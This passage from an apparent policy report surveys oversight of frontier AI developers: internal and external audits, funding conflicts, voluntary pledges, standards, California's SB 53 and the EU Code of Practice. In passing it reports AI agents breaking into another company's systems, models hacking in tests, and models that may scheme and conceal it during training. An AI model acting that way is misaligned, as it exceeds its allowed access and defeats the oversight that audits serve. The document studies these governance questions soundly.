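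Internal audit is the third line, and it has no vote on the release. Suppose the committee holds the model back, a second test a week later gives 96%, and the company releases it. The internal auditors would later check whether the testers attacked the model as hard the second time, whether the company released the same version it had tested, and whether anyone had pressured the risk team. They would report to the board, not to the managers involved. Auditors stay out of the original decision because an auditor who had helped set the 95% rule would be badly placed to criticise it.

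All of these people work for the same company. If the directors want the release as much as the chief executive does, the arrangement cannot stop it, although someone still has to overrule an objection on the record.

### Staff concerns, incidents and model weights

The auditors might never learn that the second test was easier unless a tester told them. A protected channel lets staff take a concern past their own manager, to the board or an outside body, without risking their jobs. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels, pointing to research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings together. For the most demanding audits, they also suggest paying rewards to people who reveal theft or unaccounted-for computing power.

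Incident reporting helps prevent the same accident from happening again, whether at the same company or at a rival. Experts like the idea, and no respondent to the GovAI survey by Schuett and colleagues disagreed that labs should share security information across the industry. But a company that reports an incident may get bad press, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this could lead developers to obscure what happened and outside assessors to soften their conclusions. A company would do better to decide what it will report, and to whom, before an incident occurs.

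Model weights need protection from theft, which would make many of the other safeguards irrelevant. Theft can also be hard to detect, since someone might carry the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Letting fewer people access the weights would reduce the risk, but auditors may need access.

### What internal auditors examine

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines this conflict in detail. Internal audit has been a discipline since the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. In the paper's design, a chief audit executive proposes an audit plan based on the company's biggest risks, and the board approves it. The auditors can work at three levels.

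| Level | What the auditors check | How quickly findings go out of date | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests capture the model's real abilities and its filters hold up under attack | Quickly, as new jailbreaks appear | Theft of the weights |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, weight security and incident response | More slowly | How dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions and compliance with the company's safety framework | Slowest | Whether the technical controls work |

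Governance audits are the cheapest and interfere least with releases, because they consist mainly of interviews and reading documents. Gomez and colleagues warn that they are not enough by themselves, though these advantages make them tempting for a company that wants to say it has an internal audit. In the hypothetical release, a governance audit could confirm that the risk officer had the power to refuse, but only a model-level audit could show whether 92% was the right number.

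Audits are also hard to time. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, but when Gomez and colleagues wrote, major AI models were coming out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit could easily miss two or three. They suggest yearly audits for governance, extra audits after an incident or when a model crosses a threshold, and automated checks for areas such as access logs. A company can also order a rapid review of a new problem, but this takes six to eight weeks, or up to half the time between releases. More frequent audits would also take safety staff away from their work to answer auditors' questions.

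### Access against security

Professional standards say that internal auditors should have unrestricted access to whatever they need. Gomez and colleagues sort that information into four types, which differ in how much harm a leak would do:

- **Structural:** organisation charts, board minutes and policies. A leak would be embarrassing but not very dangerous.
- **Procedural:** documents on how the controls should work. An attacker could use these to plan a way around them.
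- **Operational:** interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, which reveal how staff behave under pressure.
- **Technical:** weights, logs and test results. A leak of these could contribute to a catastrophe.

The most dangerous information is often the most useful to auditors. Without operational information, they can confirm that a rule exists but not that anyone follows it, and they can say little or nothing about the model itself without technical information.

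Gomez and colleagues propose partial access as a compromise. Auditors could work in a clean room, a closed environment that they cannot take data out of, or in time-limited sessions that the company monitors. OpenAI made a similar arrangement with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, giving it limited access to the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models. If a company still refuses, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance and explain why. Otherwise, a board might read "we found no problems" without knowing that the auditors had not been able to look.

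Staffing involves the same conflict. In-house auditors know the company and keep its secrets inside, but outsiders may feel that the company is assessing itself. If a developer recruits them from its safety teams, they could also end up auditing controls they recently designed. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company's systems, has to receive sensitive information, and may be selling consultancy to the same client.

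Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. The executive can withhold the most sensitive material and instead give the specialists checked answers to their questions. This is probably the most practical arrangement, but it makes the specialists somewhat less independent, since they have to trust the executive's answers. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models had this limitation, because METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence.

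A company can also change how much of its internal audit it outsources. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all of it in 2018, later moved to a mixed team, and by 2024 did most of the work in-house.

### What external auditors can see

Brundage and colleagues do not think internal audit is independent enough to reassure outsiders. They want external auditors with access to confidential information to check a developer's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff can use. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest comes from a short audit that takes much of what the company says on trust, and the highest from one that would catch a company determined to cheat.

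| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Staff not following the written policy |
| 2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
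| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even the highest are small for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Developers are more likely to object to giving outsiders access to confidential information than to the cost.

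Outside testers also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer. They normally send them to a model through the developer's service, so the developer can read them and could train its next model on them. Developers could avoid this by handing over the weights, but they almost never do. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a way around the problem, published in August 2026 by AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage runs. Google put the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read, and AVERI put in its encrypted questions. Both sides approved the code before it ran, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

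The method worked, with some gaps. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and verifying that the enclave was secure relied partly on Google's own services. The model was small enough to run on a single chip, unlike a frontier model. The encryption added less than 5% computing overhead. Legal agreements and code review took more effort, and better hardware will not reduce that effort much.

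A test of the finished model may still come too late. Apollo Research argues that a model could start scheming partway through training and learn to hide it before release. It wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions of the model, the training data, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Developers do some of this themselves, but outsiders cannot check a claim about training when the evidence for it is confidential.

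A developer can also exclude questions from an outside investigation before it begins. In August 2026, METR published an independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The investigators had agreed a scope with OpenAI that excluded how the behaviour arose during training and how OpenAI could address it. They spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed what the agents had done from about 1,300 transcripts, but readers had to rely on OpenAI's own account of why the agents had done it.

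### Who pays, and what auditors may publish

AI assessors get most of their money from philanthropists and from the companies they assess. Taking money from those companies is a problem even if the fee does not depend on the findings, because an assessor who writes a harsh report may not be hired again. Brundage and colleagues recall that financial auditing turned into rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis. They list other possible sources of money, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry, but do not choose one because there is little evidence on which works best. Insurers have a useful incentive to be accurate, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk.

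They also want rules on conflicts of interest. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and people who move between auditors and developers should wait before working on matters that involve their former employer. No single client should provide too much of an auditor's income. In other fields the limit is often 10% or 15%, but an AI auditor might be unable to meet it because there are so few frontier developers. A strict ban on owning shares would also be difficult, because many people who understand frontier AI used to work for these companies and still hold their stock. Brundage and colleagues would let such people assist with audits if they disclosed their holdings.

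AVERI refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of their models. Brundage has suggested that, on a larger scale, companies might pay for audits but not choose the auditor. This would remove the main reason to please a client, but the auditor would still need access. As long as audits are voluntary, a developer can decline to work with an auditor it dislikes, even one that charges nothing. Brundage and several co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in there being more of them, but the argument about access makes their own work look less reliable.

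Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. They also recommend that the report state what the auditors did not examine and why, including any refusal of access. The public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. In practice, each developer negotiates its own confidential contract, and sometimes nobody outside learns who the assessor was. After the Gemini test, AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and the public saw no score. That was reasonable for a trial of the method, but it did not help customers decide whether to trust Gemini.

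Two open letters in autumn 2026 asked for firmer terms for evaluation. One, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of assessors, asked for the conditions for credible evaluation to become standard and enforceable. The other, from researchers at two US think tanks, called for shared standards so that results would be comparable between countries. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compares these letters with two others on AI governance. Pielemeier found that few people had signed more than one of the four and saw a lack of coordination in the field.

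### The Oversight Board's advice

*Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) is an open letter of 1 October to the people building AI from the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about what users may post. The Board's position is that AI requires independent oversight and that this oversight has to be designed well. The letter begins with what AI developers have themselves told policymakers and the public for years.

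In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (July 2026), Board members Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. A company could not take back its body's funding or remove members for unwelcome rulings. Some rulings would be binding and others advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both. The body would judge the company by standards that the company could not change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law.

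By these standards, Yoshino and Lemos find Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust promising but too secretive. Directors appointed by the Trust make up a majority of Anthropic's board, which gives it more power than most outside bodies have. But the Trust's governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve for only one year, and few people understand shareholders' powers to override it.

The Oversight Board's record is fairly good. It has issued Meta more than 200 binding decisions on whether posts should stay up and more than 300 non-binding recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. Restoring a post does Meta very little harm, but delaying a frontier model could make a developer lose its lead, so an AI company might resist binding decisions much more strongly.

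The Board also illustrates the problem of who pays, since Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds it, according to Just Security. According to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026 and told members that it might stop paying after 2028. The Board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had later added enough money to keep the Board running through 2028. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the amount was not public, but that in 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years.

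As Yoshino and Lemos recommend, Meta cannot take back money it has already put into the trust. But it can decline to put in more, and a board that must ask for its next budget has some reason to be careful. Just Security does not think the funding has compromised the Board's independence so far, but suggests a fund that the whole industry pays into.

### Whether the structures become paperwork

A sceptic could reply that banks had risk officers, committees and auditors before the 2008 financial crisis, and that a company can fill all the posts and complete all the forms without changing how it works. Gomez and colleagues themselves give two examples. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017. At Boeing, audits related to the 737 MAX found that staff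 had systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

Gomez and colleagues conclude that auditors must look at what people do as well as what the documents say. The Boeing case supports this, since auditors found the problem by examining the work. An audit at Equifax that checked only the policies could have given the company good marks. But an internal auditor who finds a problem has no power to make managers fix it, so that depends on the board.

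Brundage and colleagues also take seriously the risk that audits become mere paperwork. They expect companies to aim for whatever the auditors measure, and note that standards take years to update while AI changes within months. They propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting the methods change. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body the United States created to oversee financial auditors after Enron collapsed. It could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, then check whether both teams reached the same conclusions. This would be expensive, but it is a direct way to catch auditors who only tick boxes.

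In AI itself, British and American government testers have found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then addressed them. This is encouraging evidence that outsiders can find problems developers miss, but it does not show whether a risk officer or a board committee would stop a release that the chief executive wanted.

Human factors research is relevant because how people work can differ a good deal from the written procedure. Salmon and colleagues gathered the views of ten AI safety researchers on what the discipline should contribute to AGI. They proposed that human factors practitioners work with AGI developers, take part throughout a system's life, publish where other disciplines will read them, and use their methods for analysing whole systems to identify and manage risks. The ten researchers broadly agreed that AGI could threaten humanity's existence and that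 designers should consider many human factors concepts. The paper also has ten authors, so these may be the same people, in which case their agreement is not very surprising.

The discipline had little visible influence on AGI development in 2023, but its practitioners could ask several questions about the hypothetical release. They could ask whether the risk team had a week to read the safety case or only an afternoon. They could also ask whether the person watching for misuse at three in the morning could tell a serious alert from the hundred false ones before it, and whether that person had the authority to switch the model off.

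## How recommendations enter pledges, standards and law

Almost everyone who answered GovAI's 2023 survey thought that AI developers should let outsiders audit their models. Governments and standards bodies have since written versions of that advice into pledges, technical standards and laws. Under some of these, developers are expected to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate", while in the European Union a developer that refuses it risks a fine. The people who write such texts often need the agreement of the companies that will have to follow them, and the advice tends to become less detailed or gain exceptions in the process.

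### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the Biden White House. They promised to test their systems before release, using both their own staff and outsiders, to protect unreleased model weights, to share information about risks, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Several of these practices had appeared in GovAI's survey that spring. The commitments did not cover what a company should do if a test went badly, so a company could release a model it had found dangerous and still have kept its promise to test. Researchers later scored the companies and found that they had kept some of the promises much better than others.

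The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, filled that gap. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The last promise is the conditional rule from the research on capability thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, which is one reason many of the published frameworks rely on adjectives such as "meaningful". The promise on outside testing was weaker than in 2023, since companies only had to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". A company that broke any of these promises faced bad publicity but no legal penalty.

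### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a new pledge at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign. The two-page document has two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), so the pledge isn't limited to systems that surpass people.

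The pledge had no dates at first. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. (The White House now names SpaceX in place of xAI.)

| Commitment | What the companies agreed to do, and when |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Announce a plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
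| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems found | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| An independent board committee that receives reports from all of these and ensures that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

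The pledge clearly draws heavily on the research on running an organisation. Its layers resemble the banks' three lines of defence, with an outside auditor added and a board committee above them. It also says companies should ensure that their models do not hack or otherwise access technical systems in unintended ways. This demand was prompted by events, as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed tests in which models did something of the kind. It is unusual because it concerns an outcome rather than a procedure, and nobody yet has a method that would let a company guarantee that outcome.

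The most important omission is a condition under which a company must hold back a model. None of the four commitments sets a capability threshold or a risk tolerance, and none gives a risk officer the power to refuse a release. Under the Joint Commitment, the company in the earlier invented example would need controls, but not the 95% rule that held its model back. The commitments also don't specify how much access the auditor gets or whether its findings are made public.

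The order of the deadlines also creates a problem. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before the standards to be audited are due, and its board committee is supposed to review compliance by that same due date. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even their lowest level of audit would take weeks to a few months, so some committees will probably meet before their auditor has finished anything. The first meeting could still be useful if the directors use it to discuss what the auditor will be allowed to see.

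The White House announced no means of enforcing the pledge. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball notes that Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can take action against companies that deceive their customers. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the December deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses one. The White House's own wording is softer in places, and in the statement reported by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim" to have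 their board committees meet by the end of January.

The task force may put some pressure on AI companies. When it started work in October, it told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). No statute backs the warning, but companies have some reason to heed it because the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force. However, they can't easily tell what would count as a failure.

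Opinions of the pledge vary roughly with opinions of regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as "in many ways a positive step" and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

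Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the pledge "a start". Whether it proves to be one depends largely on a less noticed part, in which the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If they agree on what an auditor must examine, a legislature could adopt the result fairly quickly. Otherwise, each of the six companies will have its own auditor checking different things.

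### Paris and Dumfries House

In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Seven weeks later, several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In the text published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". These conditions would make the commitment hard to break. A stronger passage about complying with safety standards, with independent evaluation, applies to "we", meaning all signatories together, and depends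 on standards that national authorities establish or recognise.

The Paris Call is firmer on shutdown, with developers committing to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This matches advice from AISI and others that safeguards should begin before release. Policymakers commit to providing secure channels for whistleblowers.

Sources differ on who signed the Paris Call. The Dutch text names nine countries and nine companies, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the signing. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The call sets no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

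The Dumfries House Principles, which LaCasse reported on 4 December, are broader still. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland two months earlier, and were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with relations between Britain and the United States. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Under the ten principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and people should remain in control of it. The principles also cover human dignity and the environment. They share the aims of AGI risk research but include almost none of its methods, and it is unclear whether they bind anyone.

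### Standards

Technical standards can supply detail that pledges lack, but the two best-known AI standards mainly describe how to manage risk and leave each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility and set policies), map (establish what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide which risks to deal with first and act on them). NIST recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors, or internal experts who did not work directly on the system's development. A company could therefore follow the framework without letting outsiders assess its model. The framework is voluntary, and NIST cannot punish companies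 that ignore it.

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess and treat risks, consider how its AI systems affect people and society, carry out internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and keep improving the management system. Unlike NIST's framework, it lets an organisation apply for a certificate from an outside auditor. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025.

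An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that the auditor found the required procedures in place, but not that anyone outside the company tested the model. An organisation that lets the procedures lapse can lose the certificate. In Gomez and colleagues' terms, the audit is mostly a governance audit. Bradley's objection to ISO 31000, that people cannot foresee what a superintelligence would do, also applies to ISO/IEC 42001.

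European standards are meant to have more legal effect. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. The European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission must accept them before the presumption applies. The first standards were due in 2025 but ran late, and their absence was a main argument for postponing the Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

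Most of the delayed standards cover high-risk uses of AI, not the general-purpose models behind them, so even if finished on time they would not have specified how a frontier developer should test for dangerous capabilities. The EU relies on a code of practice for general-purpose models until suitable standards exist.

### From the California Report to Senate Bill 53

California's main law on frontier AI followed a more demanding bill that failed. In 2024 the legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which, according to Lawfare, would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it would restrict all applications of frontier AI alike and did not suit the pace of the technology. He then asked a group of researchers and policy experts for concrete recommendations.

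The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Drawing on experiments, simulations and the history of other industries, it adopted the principle of "trust but verify". It argued that the state should let developers design their own safeguards because they know most about their models. But because developers also have reasons to present themselves favourably, they should disclose their evidence and let others check it. The group called for more public information, third-party assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. It also wanted a legal "safe harbour" so that developers could not sue outside researchers who tested their models in good faith.

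Three months later, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

| Recommendation in the California Report | What SB 53 requires | What the Act left out |
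|---|---|---|
| Public information about how developers manage risk | Large developers publish a framework and follow it; they report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model | A minimum standard for the safeguards |
| Assessment by third parties, with a safe harbour | Large developers describe how they use third parties | A duty to use them, and the safe harbour |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Special protection for employees who work on the most serious risks; an anonymous channel at large developers | The same protection for contractors and most other staff |
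| Reporting of incidents | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Many incidents in which nobody gets hurt |

Some of these gaps opened as the bill moved through the legislature. A July 2025 draft would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments also narrowed who qualifies as a whistleblower, which is why Winshell (2025) calls the protections an illusion in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A product engineer who notices a dangerous test result may not qualify, even though they could easily be the first to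 see it.

The legislature also kept the power to change the Act's definitions. Earlier drafts let California's Attorney General update them by regulation, but under the final Act the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, as FPF's *California’s SB 53* explains. If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the state will need a new bill to cover those models.

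### How a company's own promises become law

Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Developers previously risked only their reputations by breaking such promises, but now the state can enforce them. The legislature also avoids having to choose safeguards for a technology that changes every few months.

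However, a precise promise is riskier to make than a vague one. In the invented example, the company that required its safeguards to stop 95% of misuse attempts would violate its framework if it released the model with safeguards that stopped only 92%. A rival that had promised "appropriate" safeguards could release the same model at 80% and argue that this was appropriate. The Act limits how much a company can leave out by requiring its framework to address certain subjects, including thresholds for catastrophic risk and the security of model weights. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

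A developer can also change its framework. It must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and the old promise then lapses. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026. The Act would not have prevented such a change, but it would have required Anthropic to explain it publicly, as Anthropic did.

Someone also has to discover the violation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the Act provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the state must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is the strongest criticism of the law, because the law rests on the principle of "trust but verify". The 2030 audit requirement would have partly answered it, as would better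 protection for whistleblowers, who matter more when nobody else is checking compliance.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the Act did not cover OpenAI's hack of another company in 2026, and that its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, thinks the narrower law was a mistake. The definitions in the Act's reporting rules help to explain why the hack was not covered. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to draw out such behaviour and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts no one can fall outside these definitions, even though it may be the kind of warning the California Report wanted the state to receive.

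### Carnegie's advice on implementation

In *Trust but Verify*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) ask what California should do with its existing law, SB 53. They say that policymakers who act on too little evidence may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait for more may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because it mainly gives the state information about what developers consider dangerous, what they do about it and what goes wrong. The state can then use this information to write better rules.

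The study concentrates on choices that the statute leaves open and that will affect how well it works:

- which companies the rules should cover;
- how detailed a framework has to be;
- how officials should sort incident reports, so that a serious one does not sit in a pile of trivial ones.

The second choice matters most for preventing vague promises. If the state accepts a page of generalities as a framework, companies have every reason to write one. Requiring thresholds and test methods would give the state specific commitments to enforce with the $1 million penalty.

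Singer and colleagues also think California will need more law. They want the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first two would restore much of what the legislature had taken out. The third goes beyond SB 53, since a company could speed up its own research dramatically without releasing a model or causing an incident. The Act covers this only indirectly, by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

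The argument that a disclosure law will produce better rules is plausible, but it depends on someone acting on what is disclosed. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report said it was too early to assess how SB 53 and similar laws would affect companies' practices or the risks. Singer and colleagues also have a stake in the law. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped to lead the California Report and has since moved to Anthropic. Another now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These roles give them unusually good knowledge of the law and some reason to think well of its design.

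California has begun to move beyond disclosure. On 18 November 2026, eight days after the study appeared, Governor Newsom, who had vetoed mandatory audits in 2024, announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these broad duties.

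Independent experts, some of them from AGI risk research, drafted the Code after consulting companies and other groups. Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs, and Marta Ziosi, a co-author of the Carnegie study, was a vice-chair. The influence of that research shows in the Code's safety and security chapter. A developer that signs must consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must define levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and include a safety margin. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the developer must fix the problem before going ahead with development or release. This is very close to the sequence from risk tolerance to pause that Campos and colleagues proposed.

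The Code also requires outside evaluation, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is no more dangerous than a comparable one that has already passed, or if an early and genuine search turns up no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is understandable, since few organisations can do the work, but developers could come to rely on it routinely.

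The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice leaves the hardest number to set, the level of acceptable risk, to each company that signs it, much as the Seoul commitments do. Unlike under the Seoul commitments, signatories must give their frameworks to the AI Office, a regulator inside the European Commission, which can question the level they chose. Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General mainly asks whether a company followed its framework, while the AI Office can also ask whether the framework was good enough.

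Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign has to satisfy the AI Office by other means, which lets it choose its own method but probably leads to more questions.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

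For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the largest possible EU fine would be $1.5 billion. One violation of SB 53 would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.002% of turnover, which would hardly influence a decision to release a model worth billions. This comparison slightly understates the deterrent in California, where a company could commit several violations and would also suffer from the publicity of a lawsuit. A large maximum fine also deters nobody if the regulator never imposes fines, and in December 2026 the Commission's power to do so was four months old, too recent to show whether it would.

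### New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill than California's. The June 2025 version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The amended version drops the prohibition and relies on disclosure, but it is still stricter than California's in a few ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California,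 fines rise to as much as $3 million for repeated violations, and a new office in the state's financial regulator oversees the companies. That office could partly solve the problem that ARI identified in California, because it would be responsible for checking on developers.

Because the state laws are similar, companies can comply more easily by using much of the same framework in each state. But other states may also copy a weakness in California's text, such as a narrow definition of an incident.

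### The federal position

Congress has passed no comparable law. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that progress in AI had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force, and that consensus was hard to reach. Trump opposes new federal legislation, and Congress has tried several times to override the states' laws. ARI wrote its criticism of SB 53 in response to the idea of using the Act as a single national standard.

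The federal government has nevertheless gained considerable influence over what companies release. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Such early access is a form of outside testing, and the order came close to what researchers had been asking for, though by its own terms it created no licensing requirement.

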